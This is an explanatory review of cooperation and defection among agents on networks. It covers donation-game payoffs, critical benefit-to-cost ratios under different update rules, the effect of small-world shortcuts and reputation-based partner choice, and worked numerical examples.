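# Cooperation and Defection among AI Agents on Networks, and the Effect of Choosing Partners by Reputation

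## Cooperation, networks and reputation: the basic ideas

Software agents can trade services, such as cleaning a data set or translating documents, and each deals mostly with a few regular partners. In any trade, an agent can deliver what it promised, which uses computing time, or take its partner's work and send back nothing useful. Cheating saves that time, but if every agent cheats, all are worse off than if all had delivered. Researchers who study cooperation in networks ask when delivering or cheating spreads through such a population, and how the outcome depends on who deals with whom and on what agents know about one another's past. Most of the theory comes from evolutionary game theory, a branch of mathematics that biologists developed to study how behaviours spread when successful ones multiply. The same equations apply to agents that copy one another.

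### The donation game and the prisoner's dilemma

The simplest model of such a trade is the donation game. In *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, Nowak (2006) defines a cooperator as an individual who gives up an amount c, the cost, so that another individual gains an amount b, the benefit. A defector gives up nothing and provides nothing. If b is larger than c, two cooperators who help each other both gain b − c. Each could gain more by accepting help without giving any, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma.

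The general prisoner's dilemma has four payoffs, which Allen and Nowak (2014) label R, T, S and P in *Games on graphs*. Two cooperators each earn the reward, R, and two defectors each earn the punishment, P. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns the temptation, T, and the cooperator earns the "sucker" payoff, S. The dilemma requires T > R > P > S. The table shows the payoffs of the donation game beside those that Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009) use to introduce the dilemma in *Evolutionary game theory*.

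| Own move, partner's move | Payoff | Donation game | With b = 3, c = 1 | Example in Roca and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | R | b − c | 2 | 3 |
| Cooperate, defect | S | −c | −1 | 0 |
| Defect, cooperate | T | b | 3 | 5 |
| Defect, defect | P | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the partner does. In the donation game the gain from defecting is always c, whereas in the right-hand column it is 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. Simulation studies often fix R at 1, keep P at or near 0 and vary the temptation T, as Nowak and May did in their 1992 lattice model. With T at 1.4, defecting against a cooperator gives 1.4 times the payoff of mutual cooperation.

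In a well-mixed population, where any agent is equally likely to meet any other, this advantage is enough to eliminate cooperation. Take 100 agents, ten of them cooperators, with b = 3 and c = 1. A cooperator has nine other cooperators among its 99 possible partners, and a defector has ten. By Nowak's formulas, the average cooperator earns 3 × 9/99 − 1, or −0.73, per encounter, and the average defector earns 3 × 10/99, or 0.30. With 90 cooperators, these averages rise to 1.70 and 2.73, but defectors still lead by 1.03. In a population of N agents, the lead is c + b/(N − 1), however many cooperators there are. If agents tend to copy those who earn more, the number of cooperators therefore shrinks, and the average payoff, which is 2 when everyone cooperates, falls towards 0.

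### Networks and how to measure them

Few real agents interact with everyone, so we represent their interactions as a network, in which each node is an agent and a link joins each pair that interacts. An agent's degree, k, is its number of partners, or neighbours. The clustering coefficient measures how often an agent's neighbours are also neighbours of each other. It is the share of pairs of an agent's neighbours that are linked, averaged over all agents. *Small worlds* defines the characteristic path length as the number of links on the shortest route between two nodes, averaged over all pairs.

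A ring lattice places agents in a circle and links each one to its nearest neighbours on both sides. With 1,000 agents and ten partners each, its clustering is 2/3 (it approaches 3/4 at higher degrees). *On Small-World Networks* (2021) approximates the path length as n/(2k), where n is the number of agents and k is the number of partners each has, which gives about 50. A network with the same number of links placed between random pairs of agents has a path length of about ln(n)/ln(k), or 3, and clustering of about k/n, or 0.01. Its agents are close to one another but have almost no partners in common. Some regular networks also lack clustering. A square lattice where each agent has four neighbours contains no triangles, so its clustering is zero, while one with eight neighbours has many.

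A small-world network combines the tight neighbourhoods of the ring with the short paths of the random network. Watts and Strogatz built theirs by starting from a ring lattice and moving one end of each link, with probability p, to a random agent. The textbook *Complex and Adaptive Dynamical Systems* (2008) puts the useful range at p of about 0.01 to 0.1, where paths are already short and clustering is still very high. This is because one long-range link shortens the routes of all the agents near its two ends, but moving it breaks only the few triangles it belonged to.

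An experimenter can create such shortcuts by rewiring existing links or by adding new ones. The ring above has 5,000 links. Rewiring 50 of them leaves the average degree at 10, although, as *Scaling and percolation in the small-world network model* points out, the degree of a particular node may change. Adding 50 new links and removing none raises the average to 10.1, and adding 500 raises it to 11. An experimenter who adds shortcuts therefore changes both the reach of the links and the number of partners. The number of partners has its own effect on cooperation. In one well-known result, selection favours cooperation only if b/c exceeds k.

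In a scale-free network, most agents have few links and a few hubs have very many, so the way payoffs are counted also matters. Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues, in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, add up what an agent earns from all its partners, while Allen and Nowak take the average. If all agents have the same number of links, the two methods differ only by a constant factor. With hubs, the results can diverge widely. A hub with 200 cooperating partners collects 200 benefits in a round, so summing makes its behaviour look far more worth copying than averaging does.

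### Update rules

In the basic models an agent always cooperates or always defects, and it changes its strategy only through an update rule. These are the common ones:

- Unconditional imitation: the agent copies its best-paid neighbour, provided that neighbour earned more than the agent did.
- Replicator rule: the agent looks at one random neighbour and, if the neighbour earned more, copies it with a probability proportional to the difference.
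- Fermi rule: the agent looks at one random neighbour and copies it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where d is the neighbour's payoff minus the agent's own and β is the strength of selection. When d is 2, this gives 88% for β = 1 and 50.5% for β = 0.01. The second case, nearly a coin toss, is an example of weak selection.
- Death-birth updating: a random agent gives up its strategy, and its neighbours compete to fill the place with chances proportional to their fitness, which is a baseline plus the payoff from the game.
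- Birth-death updating: the model draws an agent with probability proportional to fitness, and that agent's strategy replaces the strategy of a random neighbour.
- Best response: the agent works out which move would pay most against its neighbours' current moves and, with some probability, adopts it.

Unlike the others, an agent using best response copies nobody. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma the best reply is always to defect, so this agent never cooperates, whatever the network. The protection a network gives unconditional cooperators depends on agents imitating success, which is a substantial assumption about an AI system.

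Roca and colleagues note that the choice of rule generally does not change the outcome in a well-mixed population, but becomes crucial once the population has structure. A small example can show this.

### How a cluster protects cooperators

Suppose 100 agents form a ring, each interacting only with its two neighbours, and ten adjacent agents cooperate while the rest defect. An agent earns b for each cooperating neighbour, and a cooperator loses c for each neighbour, again with b = 3 and c = 1. A cooperator inside the block earns 6 − 2 = 4. The cooperator at either end earns 3 − 2 = 1, the defector next to it earns 3, and all the other defectors earn 0. The average is 3.4 for cooperators and 0.07 for defectors. Ten cooperators in a hundred did worse than defectors when everyone mixed, but they do far better on the ring because only two of the 90 defectors have a cooperating neighbour.

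The block can grow or shrink only at its ends. Under death-birth updating, if the last cooperator gives up its strategy, a cooperator earning 4 and a defector earning 3 compete to replace it, so the place will more likely stay cooperative. If the defector just outside the block gives up its strategy instead, a cooperator earning 1 competes with a defector earning 0, and the cooperator again has the better chance. The block therefore tends to grow. Under birth-death updating, only the two agents at the boundary matter. The cooperator earns 1 and the defector earns 3, so the block tends to shrink. Under unconditional imitation, the block stays the same size, because the last cooperator's best-paid neighbour is also a cooperator and the defector just outside earns more than both of its neighbours.

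Adding a shortcut from a cooperator inside the block to a defector on the far side of the ring lowers the cooperator's payoff from 4 to 3 and raises the defector's from 0 to 3. The link exposes the interior of the block to exploitation, but it could also spread cooperation, since the distant defector may later copy the cooperator. The definition of a long-range link doesn't determine which effect is larger.

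This example started with ten cooperators already in place. A single cooperator on the same ring earns −2, while each of its neighbours earns 3. Invasion means that a strategy which starts with one or a few agents becomes more common, and fixation means that it takes over the whole population. A strategy's chance of fixation is usually compared with that of a strategy that has no effect on fitness, which takes over from a single agent with probability 1/N in a population of N. Ohtsuki and colleagues say that selection favours the emergence of cooperation when a single cooperator's chance of fixation is above 1/N. By this definition, cooperation can be favoured even when it is unlikely to take over. In a population of 100, a chance of 1.2% would qualify, even though the cooperator would fail 988 times in 1,000.

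The block provides assortment, meaning that cooperators have more cooperating partners than defectors do. On the ring, a cooperator has 1.8 cooperating partners on average and a defector has 0.02. Agents don't have to seek out their own kind, because an agent that copies a neighbour ends up next to someone with the same strategy. Allen and Nowak calculate the assortment exactly for the case where payoffs have no influence and random changes produce both strategies equally often. If q is the probability that two agents' strategies descend from the same source with no random change in between, then a cooperator's partner is also a cooperator with probability (1 + q)/2. With q = 0.6 that is 80%, compared with 50% for agents with no common source.

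### Two uses of a reputation record

So far, no agent knows anything about another's past. Agents that meet repeatedly can practise direct reciprocity, where each responds to how the other has treated it. With a reputation record, an agent can also respond to how a stranger has treated others, which is indirect reciprocity. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* describes direct reciprocity as relying on individual memories and indirect reciprocity as relying on a group's collective memory. The review *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* breaks indirect reciprocity into two steps: A observes that B helps C, and then A helps B. The simplest record is an image score, which goes up by one when an agent helps and down by one when it refuses. According to Nowak, indirect reciprocity can support cooperation only if the probability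 of knowing another agent's reputation exceeds c/b, which is one third when b = 3 and c = 1.

Suppose a trading agent learns that one of its regular partners has cheated others. It can keep the partner but stop delivering to it, which is indirect reciprocity, or it can drop the partner and trade with an agent that has a better record, which is partner choice. Roberts (2015), in *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, separates the two because an agent that refuses to help damages its own record, where a simple score cannot distinguish refusal from cheating. The agent can avoid this damage by finding a reputable partner and helping that partner instead.

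Roberts simulated both arrangements in groups of 100, where each act of help gave the recipient twice what the donor gave up. When the program assigned partners at random and agents could only help or refuse, 52% of moves were cooperative. This rose to 96% when agents could pass over candidates until they found one with a positive score. The gap was this large partly because agents in the main simulations could see every score in the group and search without losing any payoff. Only donors could choose their partners.

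Agents on a network can use reputation to decide whom to help or whom to have as partners. Refusing to help leaves every link in place, but choosing partners changes the network, so its degree, clustering and assortment depend on the agents' behaviour. A defector may then lose its partners as well as their help. According to *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation*, whether this makes a good reputation worth maintaining depends on the size of the population, how reliably scores pass between agents, how many interactions lie ahead, and whether reputation is a valid signal of cooperation.

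### What "AI agent" means in this literature

The term "agent" covers three different things. In most simulations, an agent is a strategy plus an update rule that the researcher wrote in advance. In reinforcement learning, an agent is a policy, a mapping from observations to actions, which a training algorithm adjusts by trial and error to increase reward. In more recent experiments, the agent is a large language model that receives a text prompt describing the game, the partners and perhaps their records, and answers with a move.

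Findings about one kind of agent may not hold for another, largely because their update rules differ. A simulated agent is programmed to copy a successful neighbour. A learning agent may never see its neighbours' payoffs and adjust only to its own reward. A language model's choices may depend more on the wording of the prompt or patterns from its training text than on any payoff.

Mathematics and simulation can show what follows from a given set of rules on a given network. Experiments with people can show whether they behave as those rules assume. Tests of learning agents and language models can show what particular systems do under particular conditions. Observation of markets and deployed agents can show what happens in actual use, but usually can't isolate the cause.

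## Mathematical results on fixed networks

If a network's links never change and payoffs only slightly influence who copies whom, we can calculate the critical ratio, the value that b/c must exceed for selection to favour cooperation. Ohtsuki and colleagues found the simplest rule in 2006. Under death-birth updating on a large network, b/c must exceed k, the number of partners each agent has. With b = 3 and c = 1, selection favours cooperators on a ring, where k = 2, but not on a square lattice, where k = 4.

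### Why b/c must exceed k

Suppose a cooperator and a defector are among the k neighbours competing for an empty place under death-birth updating. The cooperator has lost c for each of its k partners, or ck in total. It can make up this loss only if it has more cooperating partners than the defector has.

Both competitors border the empty place, so its former occupant gave them the same amount. Any difference in what they received comes from their other k − 1 partners. Since agents copy their neighbours, a cooperator's partner is more likely to cooperate than a defector's partner. If cooperators make up a share p of a large population, a cooperator's partner cooperates with probability (1 + (k − 2)p)/(k − 1), and a defector's partner with probability (k − 2)p/(k − 1). With k = 4 and p = 0.3, these are 53% and 20%. Among its three other partners, the cooperator then has an average of 1.6 who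 cooperate, and the defector has 0.6.

The difference is one partner, whatever the values of k and p. The cooperator therefore gains b more than the defector and loses ck more, so its net payoff is higher if b > ck.

Under birth-death updating this advantage disappears, because a cooperator competes directly with its own partners. When a cooperator and a defector are linked, either may replace the other. The cooperator still has one more cooperating partner among the k − 1 others, but the defector also has the cooperator itself as a partner. On average both receive the same help, but only the cooperator loses payoff by helping. In the ring example, the two agents at the boundary each had one cooperating partner, but the cooperator earned 1 and the defector 3. *Properties of interaction networks, structure coefficients, and benefit-to-cost ratios* (Richter, 2018) omits birth-death updating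 from its calculations because it never favours cooperators.

A third rule, imitation updating, gives an intermediate result. The agent either keeps its own strategy or copies a neighbour's, with probabilities proportional to fitness. It therefore also competes with its partners, and b/c must exceed k + 2.

### Population size and long-range links

The 2006 derivation relied on pair approximation, which tracks the strategies of linked pairs and ignores larger patterns. Chen (2011), in *Sharp benefit-to-cost rules for the evolution of cooperation on regular graphs*, replaced it with a proof for populations of any size. His result covers every connected network where all agents have the same number of partners, which mathematicians call a regular graph. Rearranged, his condition for death-birth updating says that b/c must exceed

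(N − 2)/(N/k − 2),

where N is the number of agents. For N = 100 and k = 4 this is 98/23, or about 4.26. The table gives the critical ratio for other cases, all calculated from Chen's conditions except the last row.

| Update rule | Agents | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 6 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death-birth | 1,000 | 2.00 | 4.02 | 6.06 | 10.18 |
| Death-birth | 100 | 2.04 | 4.26 | 6.68 | 12.25 |
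| Imitation | 100 | 4.19 | 6.56 | 9.14 | 15.10 |
| Birth-death | any | none | none | none | none |

In small populations, the requirement rises quickly with k. Once each agent is linked to half the population, N/k − 2 is zero and no benefit is large enough.

The formula depends on N and k but not on where the links go. In a ring of 100 agents, each linked to its two nearest neighbours on either side, we can replace two links, A–B and C–D, with A–D and C–B, and every agent still has four partners. Repeating this can shorten the average path between agents from about 13 links to about 3, but the critical ratio remains 4.26 as long as the network stays connected. Under these assumptions, shortcuts both expose cooperators to defectors and help cooperation spread, and the two effects cancel out.

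Adding shortcuts, by contrast, raises the critical ratio. If every agent on the ring gains one long-range link and loses none, k becomes 5 and the ratio rises to 5.44. With two extra links each, it rises to 6.68. Extra links to nearby agents would raise the ratio by the same amount, so the length of the new links doesn't matter. If cooperation falls when an experimenter adds shortcuts, the cause may therefore be the larger number of partners.

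This conclusion doesn't extend to the rewiring that Watts and Strogatz used, because that leaves some agents with more partners than others, and Chen's theorem doesn't cover such networks. The theorem also assumes that the first cooperators, however many there are, appear in random places. Richter calculated the effect of particular starting positions for populations of 8 to 14 agents, on up to 10,000 regular networks for each combination of size and degree. For a given size and degree, a single cooperator had the same prospects on every network, but the prospects of two or more depended on the network and on where they stood. *Fixation probabilities for any configuration of two strategies on regular graphs* (2016) gives an example with eight agents and four partners each, in which selection can never favour a single cooperator but can favour several arrangements of two or more. The wiring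 may therefore have a large effect on the prospects of cooperators that enter the network as a group.

### Networks with unequal numbers of partners

Most real networks aren't regular. *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* (Allen, Lippner and colleagues, 2016) presents a method that works for any network under weak selection. It begins by tracing each agent's strategy back in time, from the agent to the neighbour it copied, then to the neighbour that one had copied, and so on. This path is a random walk along the links. Where the walks from two agents meet, their strategies have a common source. The longer the walks take to meet, on average, the more time the two agents spend with different strategies.

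Let t1, t2 and t3 be the average meeting times for agents at the two ends of a random walk of one, two or three steps. Two agents that compete for an empty place are two steps apart, because both border it. The method therefore compares a cooperator with an agent two steps away:

- The cooperator pays the cost all the time. Its competitor has a different strategy for a time t2 and pays nothing then, so the cooperator's extra cost is c × t2.
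- The cooperator's partners are one step from it and the competitor's partners are three steps from it. The first group shares its strategy for longer, by t3 − t1, so its extra benefit is b × (t3 − t1).

Cooperation has the advantage if the extra benefit is larger, so the critical ratio is t2/(t3 − t1). For 100 agents with four partners each, the three times are 99, 98 and 122, and the ratio is again 98/23. On an irregular network, a computer finds the times by solving one linear equation for each pair of agents, or 4,950 equations for 100 agents.

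A star, in which one hub is linked to many leaves and the leaves have no other links, never supports cooperation. When the hub gives up its strategy, the leaves compete to pass on theirs. The hub is their only partner, so they have all received the same help, but the cooperating leaves are worse off by c. When a leaf gives up its strategy, it can only copy the hub, so payoffs make no difference. A three-step walk ends at the same kind of node as a one-step walk, so the difference in meeting times, t3 − t1, is zero.

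One added link changes this. If two stars with many leaves are joined at their hubs, the critical ratio falls to 5/2. With only ten leaves on each star it is 2.67. For m large stars whose hubs all have links to one another, the formula is

(3m − 1)/(2m − 2),

which gives 2 for three stars and 1.61 for ten, and approaches 3/2 as m grows. The likely reason is that whole stars now compete. A cooperating hub with cooperating leaves earns close to b − c per partner, while a defecting hub with defecting leaves earns almost nothing, so the first hub has the better chance of spreading its strategy to the second. These figures use average payoffs. Allen and colleagues derive a separate formula for agents that add up what they earn from all partners.

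The average degree of such joined stars is about 2, so their critical ratio of 3/2 is below it. Critical ratios below the average degree are rare. Allen and colleagues calculated the ratio for 1.3 million random networks of 100 to 150 agents. Selection could not favour cooperation at any benefit on 29% of them, and the critical ratio was above the average degree on all the rest. They also found six-agent networks with the same numbers of partners (3, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1) but different critical ratios. Rewiring a network whose agents have unequal numbers of partners can therefore help or harm cooperation even if each agent keeps the same number.

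The number of links can also be misleading when agents use some of them more than others. Suppose each of 100 agents interacts with all the others, but 100 times as often with one regular partner as with anyone else. About half of its interactions are then with that partner. By the formula of Allen and colleagues, the critical ratio is 4.1, close to that of a network where each agent has four partners, although every agent here has 99. If all links had equal weight, selection would never favour cooperation. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* (Allen, Lippner and Nowak, 2019) calls the number of partners an agent effectively has its "effective degree". For trading agents, this suggests that occasional dealings with many strangers need not undermine cooperation as long as most trade stays within a few steady partnerships.

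### Sparse links between groups

The joined stars show that two groups can support cooperation together when neither can alone. *Conjoining uncooperative societies facilitates evolution of cooperation* (Fotouhi, Momeni and colleagues, 2018) studies this effect for many kinds of groups, including cliques, in which every agent has a link to every other. A single clique never supports cooperation because an agent that helps its partners helps all its competitors. Joining two cliques of n agents each by one link gives a finite critical ratio, but it grows roughly as n². Placing an intermediary agent on the link lowers the ratio to about 0.4n², and placing two in a row lowers it to about 4n.

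For cliques of 100 agents, these estimates come to 10,000, 4,000 and 400. Ten such cliques in a ring, each linked to the next, need a ratio of about 125. Few services are worth 125 times what they cost to provide, so the result for large cliques is mostly of theoretical interest. Star-shaped groups need much lower ratios. A ring of m large stars has the same critical ratio as m large stars whose hubs are all connected, so the number of links among the hubs makes no difference in this limit. The ratio is lower when the stars are equal in size. Two equal stars need a ratio of 2.5, but two stars need about 4.5 if one has ten times as many leaves as the other.

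Allen and colleagues' results for islands explain why cliques and stars differ so much. In this model, agents have strong links to everyone on their own island and weak links to everyone else. For islands of equal size, the critical ratio is lowest when the links between islands are extremely weak. For a hundred agents, it is then 2,401 with two islands, 10.8 with ten, and 4.26 with twenty islands of five, the same as on any regular network with four partners each. Dividing a population into groups helps cooperation to the extent that it leaves each agent with few partners. The links between groups then let a successful group's strategy spread.

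A critical ratio does not measure how long cooperation takes to spread. This may be why cooperation did better in the simulations in *Spreading of cooperative behaviour across interdependent groups* (2013) with an intermediate share of links between groups than with a very small one.

### Programmed agents among agents that copy

So far, every agent on the network has been free to change its strategy. Fu, Chen and Christakis (2026), in *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems*, added programmed agents that never change. The ordinary agents cooperate or defect, use death-birth updating and copy only one another. The programmed agents occupy random positions and affect the payoffs of their neighbours. Fu and colleagues compared two types:

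- A tit-for-tat-like agent treats its partners as they treat it. A cooperator earns b − c from it and a defector earns 0.
- A neutral agent gives nothing and takes nothing, so both earn 0.

Ordinary agents also switch strategy at random from time to time, so neither strategy wins for good. Selection favours cooperation if, in the long run, more than half of the ordinary agents cooperate. When b/c is below k, this requires a minimum share of programmed agents:

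- Tit-for-tat-like agents: (kc/b − 1)/(k − 1)
- Neutral agents: (kc/b − 1)/((k − 1)c/b)

When k = 4 and b/c = 2.5, c/b is 0.4 and the numerator is 1.6 − 1 = 0.6 in both cases. The minimum share is then 0.6/3 = 0.2 for tit-for-tat-like agents and 0.6/1.2 = 0.5 for neutral agents.

The b/c > k rule explains why agents that do nothing can help cooperation. Half of an agent's potential partners are now neutral, so it has fewer partners that it can help or exploit. When two ordinary agents are linked, each has the other as a partner and, on average, 1.5 more ordinary partners among its remaining three. The total of 2.5 equals b/c at the threshold.

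The benefit depends on the assumption that a cooperator loses nothing when it meets a neutral agent. If the programmed agents accepted help and gave none, a cooperator would get a payoff of −c from each one. Substituting this into Fu and colleagues' general formula shows that no share of such agents would protect cooperators when b/c is below k.

Adding programmed agents beyond the minimum share increases cooperation only up to a point. They improve the payoffs of cooperators relative to defectors, but they also leave ordinary agents with fewer ordinary neighbours to copy. An agent with four ordinary neighbours is more likely to copy a successful one, but an agent with only one will copy it regardless of what it earns, so selection has no effect there. In our example, the best share under the formula is about 0.5 for tit-for-tat-like agents and about 0.7 for neutral ones. As the share approaches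 1, cooperation returns to 50%, the level produced by random copying.

Fu and colleagues checked their formula in simulations with 800 agents, four partners each and b/c = 3.5. Cooperation peaked when programmed agents made up 40% to 50% of the network. The simulations matched the formula well until programmed agents outnumbered ordinary ones, leaving too few ordinary agents for the approximation to hold. In further simulations, language models controlled the added agents, and there was again a minimum share and a best share of added agents. The ordinary agents in these runs still followed the copying rule, so we can't infer from them how people would respond.

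### Weak selection and the size of the effect

These formulas are exact only when payoffs have a very small influence on copying, a condition called weak selection. Allen and colleagues simulated four kinds of random network with a cost equal to 2.5% of an agent's fitness, and their critical ratios were still accurate. Much of the simulation literature uses far stronger selection, where the formulas may not hold. A practical reason for assuming weak selection is that no efficient general method can predict the winner for selection of arbitrary strength unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

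The other main assumption is that agents copy successful neighbours. Depending on the exact form of copying, the critical ratio for the same network can be 4.26, 6.56 or nonexistent (see the table above). It is therefore an open question whether the b/c > k rule applies to people or language models. Researchers have tested it on both.

Even where all the assumptions hold, the critical ratio doesn't say how much a network helps cooperators. McAvoy and Allen (2019), in *Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection*, calculate the chance of fixation from any starting arrangement, which shows both whether selection favours a strategy and by how much. For one cooperator in a random place, the chance is approximately

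1/N + (δ/2N) × (b(t3 − t1) − c × t2),

where δ is the strength of selection. Two networks can rank differently by this measure than by their critical ratios.

A network with a lower critical ratio can still give a lone cooperator a smaller chance of taking over. The critical ratio is 4.26 for a regular network of 100 agents with four partners each, and 2.54 for a pair of joined stars with 49 leaves each. With b = 10, c = 1 and δ = 0.001, a lone cooperator's chance of taking over is 1.066% on the regular network and 1.007% on the stars, compared with 1% for a strategy that has no effect on payoffs. The stars give cooperators the better chance only when b/c is below about 4.4.

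## Simulations of long-range links and the spread of defection

The formulas for critical ratios hold when payoffs barely influence copying. Many simulations instead use unconditional imitation, in which an agent copies the neighbour with the highest payoff, even if that payoff is only slightly higher than its own. Nowak and May introduced the best-known model of this kind in 1992. They put agents on a square lattice and found that cooperators and defectors could coexist even though no agent remembered earlier rounds. Later researchers added long-range links to such models and got results that seem to conflict.

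### Cooperators and defectors on a lattice

In *Evolutionary Dynamics*, Nowak (2006) describes a version where each agent's neighbours are the eight adjacent squares, including diagonals. As in the 1992 model, R is 1, T varies, and the other payoffs are 0 or very close to it. In each round, every agent plays all its neighbours and adds up its payoffs, and then all agents update simultaneously. The model is deterministic after the initial placement.

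A lone cooperator among defectors earns nothing and vanishes in one round. A lone defector among cooperators earns 8T, while its neighbours earn 7 and the agents beyond them earn 8, so all eight neighbours copy it if T is above 1. Each defector in the resulting square of nine has fewer cooperators to exploit, so the middle one earns 0, the four on the sides earn 3T and the four at the corners earn 5T. The cooperators just outside the square have neighbours further out that earn 8, so the square grows only if 5T is more than 8, which means T above 1.6. If T is below 1.4, the square shrinks back to a single defector and the cycle starts again.

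A square of nine cooperators can grow among defectors if T is below 1.67. Clusters of cooperators and clusters of defectors can therefore both grow when T is between 1.6 and 1.67. Nowak found that clusters in this range keep colliding and breaking up, but the share of cooperators settles at about 30% from most starting arrangements. Cooperators dominate when T is below this range, and defectors dominate when it is above.

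Schweitzer, Behera and Mühlenbein, in *Evolution of Cooperation in a Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma* (2002), worked out such limits for a lattice with four neighbours, where they depend on what happens at the boundary between a cooperating region and a defecting one. A cooperator at the boundary usually earns less than the defectors it faces. It still keeps cooperating if it has a neighbour deeper inside the region that earns more than they do. With Nowak and May's payoffs, there are three outcomes:

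- T below 1.33: a cooperator inside the region earns 4, and a defector with three cooperating neighbours earns 3T, which is less. The defectors stall, and cooperators become the majority in large regions with narrow bands of defectors between them.
- T between 1.33 and 1.5: that defector now earns more than 4 and can break into the region. Cooperators still advance elsewhere, because a cooperator with three cooperating neighbours earns 3 and a defector with two earns 2T. The pattern never settles, and cooperators are a minority.
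- T between 1.5 and 2: cooperators can displace only defectors that have a single cooperating neighbour. They survive in small clusters some distance apart.

Defectors never take over completely in this version, because two defectors that meet earn nothing. If they each earn P instead, defectors are certain to take over when T + 3P is more than 4R, because a defector with just one cooperating neighbour then earns more than a cooperator surrounded by cooperators. Just below this limit there is a fifth regime, in which a perfectly straight boundary holds but defectors win from any irregular start. With the textbook payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, which lie on the edge of that regime, cooperators die out from a random start. Simulations that set P to 0 therefore favour cooperators.

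Schweitzer and colleagues also started simulations with nine cooperators among 1,600 agents. With R = 3, S = 0, T = 3.5 and P = 0.5, the cooperators grew to 52% of the population. With T = 4.5 and P = 1, they stopped growing at 13 agents. Under the first set of payoffs, cooperators reached 95% when agents also played with others two steps away but still copied only their four nearest neighbours. When this version started from a random half-and-half mixture, cooperators nearly died out within three rounds, but the few surviving clusters then expanded to 95%. Playing with more distant partners can thus increase cooperation as long as copying stays local, though cooperators risk dying out early.

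### An invasion on a ring

Two agents joined by a long-range link usually play against each other and can copy each other's strategies. We can work out the link's effect by hand on a ring where each agent has two neighbours on either side, with T = 1.2, R = 1 and the other payoffs 0. Everyone cooperates and earns 4 until one agent switches to defection.

1. The defector earns 4 × 1.2 = 4.8. Its four neighbours each have one cooperating partner fewer and earn 3. The best-paid cooperators they can see earn 4, so all four copy the defector, and the patch grows to five.
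2. The middle defector now earns 0, the two beside it earn 1.2 and the two at the ends earn 2.4. Each end defector has a cooperating neighbour that earns 3, so it goes back to cooperating. The patch shrinks to three.
3. All three defectors earn 2.4. The outer two each have a cooperating neighbour that earns 3, and they switch. The middle one has only cooperating neighbours that earn 2, so it keeps defecting. The patch is back to one agent, and the cycle repeats.

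The patch never grows beyond five agents, but it never disappears either.

Now suppose the first defector also has a link to X, a cooperator on the far side of the ring. The defector earns 6 in the first round, while X and its other neighbours each earn 4, so X copies the defector. In the next round X earns 4.8, and its four nearest neighbours copy it. The table shows the number of defectors at the start of each round.

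| Round | Without the link | With the link: first patch | With the link: patch around X | With the link: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 6 |

From the second round on, the two patches grow and shrink one round apart, and there are six defectors on average instead of three. Rewiring one of the defector's four links to X, instead of adding a fifth, would also have started the second patch, because the defector would have earned 4.8, still more than 4.

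A shortcut between two cooperators has the opposite effect. Suppose the first defector has no shortcut, but a cooperator three steps away is linked to another cooperator far off. The nearer cooperator then has five cooperating partners and earns 5, more than the defector's 4.8. Two of the defector's neighbours are also neighbours of this cooperator, so they copy it and stay cooperative. With hundreds of shortcuts, both effects occur at once, and we need a simulation to tell which is larger.

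### More defectors at moderate rewiring

Abramson and Kuperman, in *Social games in a social network* (2001), used the same payoffs and copying rule on rings of 1,000 agents. They rewired the links as Watts and Strogatz had, with probabilities from 0 (the intact ring) to 1 (a random network). Half the agents, chosen at random, started as cooperators. After each round, the program switched the strategy of one random agent, because otherwise the population froze in a fixed pattern. On a mostly cooperative network, most of these switches create a new defector. The simulation therefore tests whether cooperators can survive on a network and how well the network limits the spread of defection when new defectors keep appearing.

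With four partners per agent on average and T near 1.2, about 20% of agents defected on the ring. Nearly 40% defected on the small-world network, where the rewiring probability was about 0.1. On more random networks, the share fell back to about 20%.

Abramson and Kuperman suggest that cooperators with four partners survive in small, compact groups. A few rewired links scatter the members of such a group around the network, where they face more defectors. With many rewired links, scattered cooperators become connected to one another again and can survive. Abramson and Kuperman present this as a conjecture and do not test it by following individual groups.

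The result depends on the number of partners. With six partners and the same temptation, the share of defectors dipped slightly at moderate rewiring instead of rising. With eight it had a small peak, and with ten or more it changed in only one direction as rewiring increased. Abramson and Kuperman argue that cooperators with more than four partners need larger groups, because defectors at the edge can reach further in, and that shortcuts may join distant groups into large enough clusters. But they say this does not explain the dip at six partners. At other temptations, defection peaked with six partners, just as it did with four.

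A hand calculation doesn't explain the dip either. On an intact ring with six partners each and T = 1.2, a lone defector's patch grows to seven, then shrinks to three and then to one. The cycle is nearly the same with four partners, so the difference probably comes from how patches and shortcuts interact. The dip was small and occurred at only one value of T, so it is weak evidence that six partners make small-world networks safe for cooperators.

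The number of agents that changed strategy in a round also rose with rewiring, at every level of temptation and number of partners studied. The ring and the random network could have the same share of defectors, about 20%, while agents on the random network switched more often. A partner's last move would therefore be a poorer guide to its next for anyone choosing a trading partner on the random network.

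### Faster spread in either direction

In *Spatial prisoner's dilemma optimally played in small-world networks* (2003), Masuda and Aihara reached a more favourable conclusion. They simulated 3,600 agents with eight partners each, on a ring and on a square lattice. Agents again summed their payoffs from all partners and copied the neighbour with the highest total. The rewiring method kept every agent at eight partners, so no agent could get a higher total just by having more links.

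When the temptation T was below about 1.3, nearly everyone ended up cooperating on every network. Between about 1.3 and 2.3, more rewiring led to fewer cooperators, and above that range cooperators died out on every network. Shortcuts never substantially raised the final level of cooperation, but they made the population reach its final state sooner. At T = 1.7, starting from equal numbers of both strategies, the small-world network quickly reached a level of cooperation only slightly below that of the intact ring. Masuda and Aihara call this combination of speed and a fairly high final level "optimal".

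Shortcuts sped up the spread of defection as well as cooperation. At T = 1.1, a population that started with 10% cooperators became fully cooperative, and did so faster with more rewiring. At T = 3, a population that started with only 0.5% defectors lost all its cooperators, again faster with more rewiring. In both cases one strategy spread much like an infection, and shorter paths brought it to distant agents sooner. A designer therefore needs to know which strategy will win before adding shortcuts to spread cooperation.

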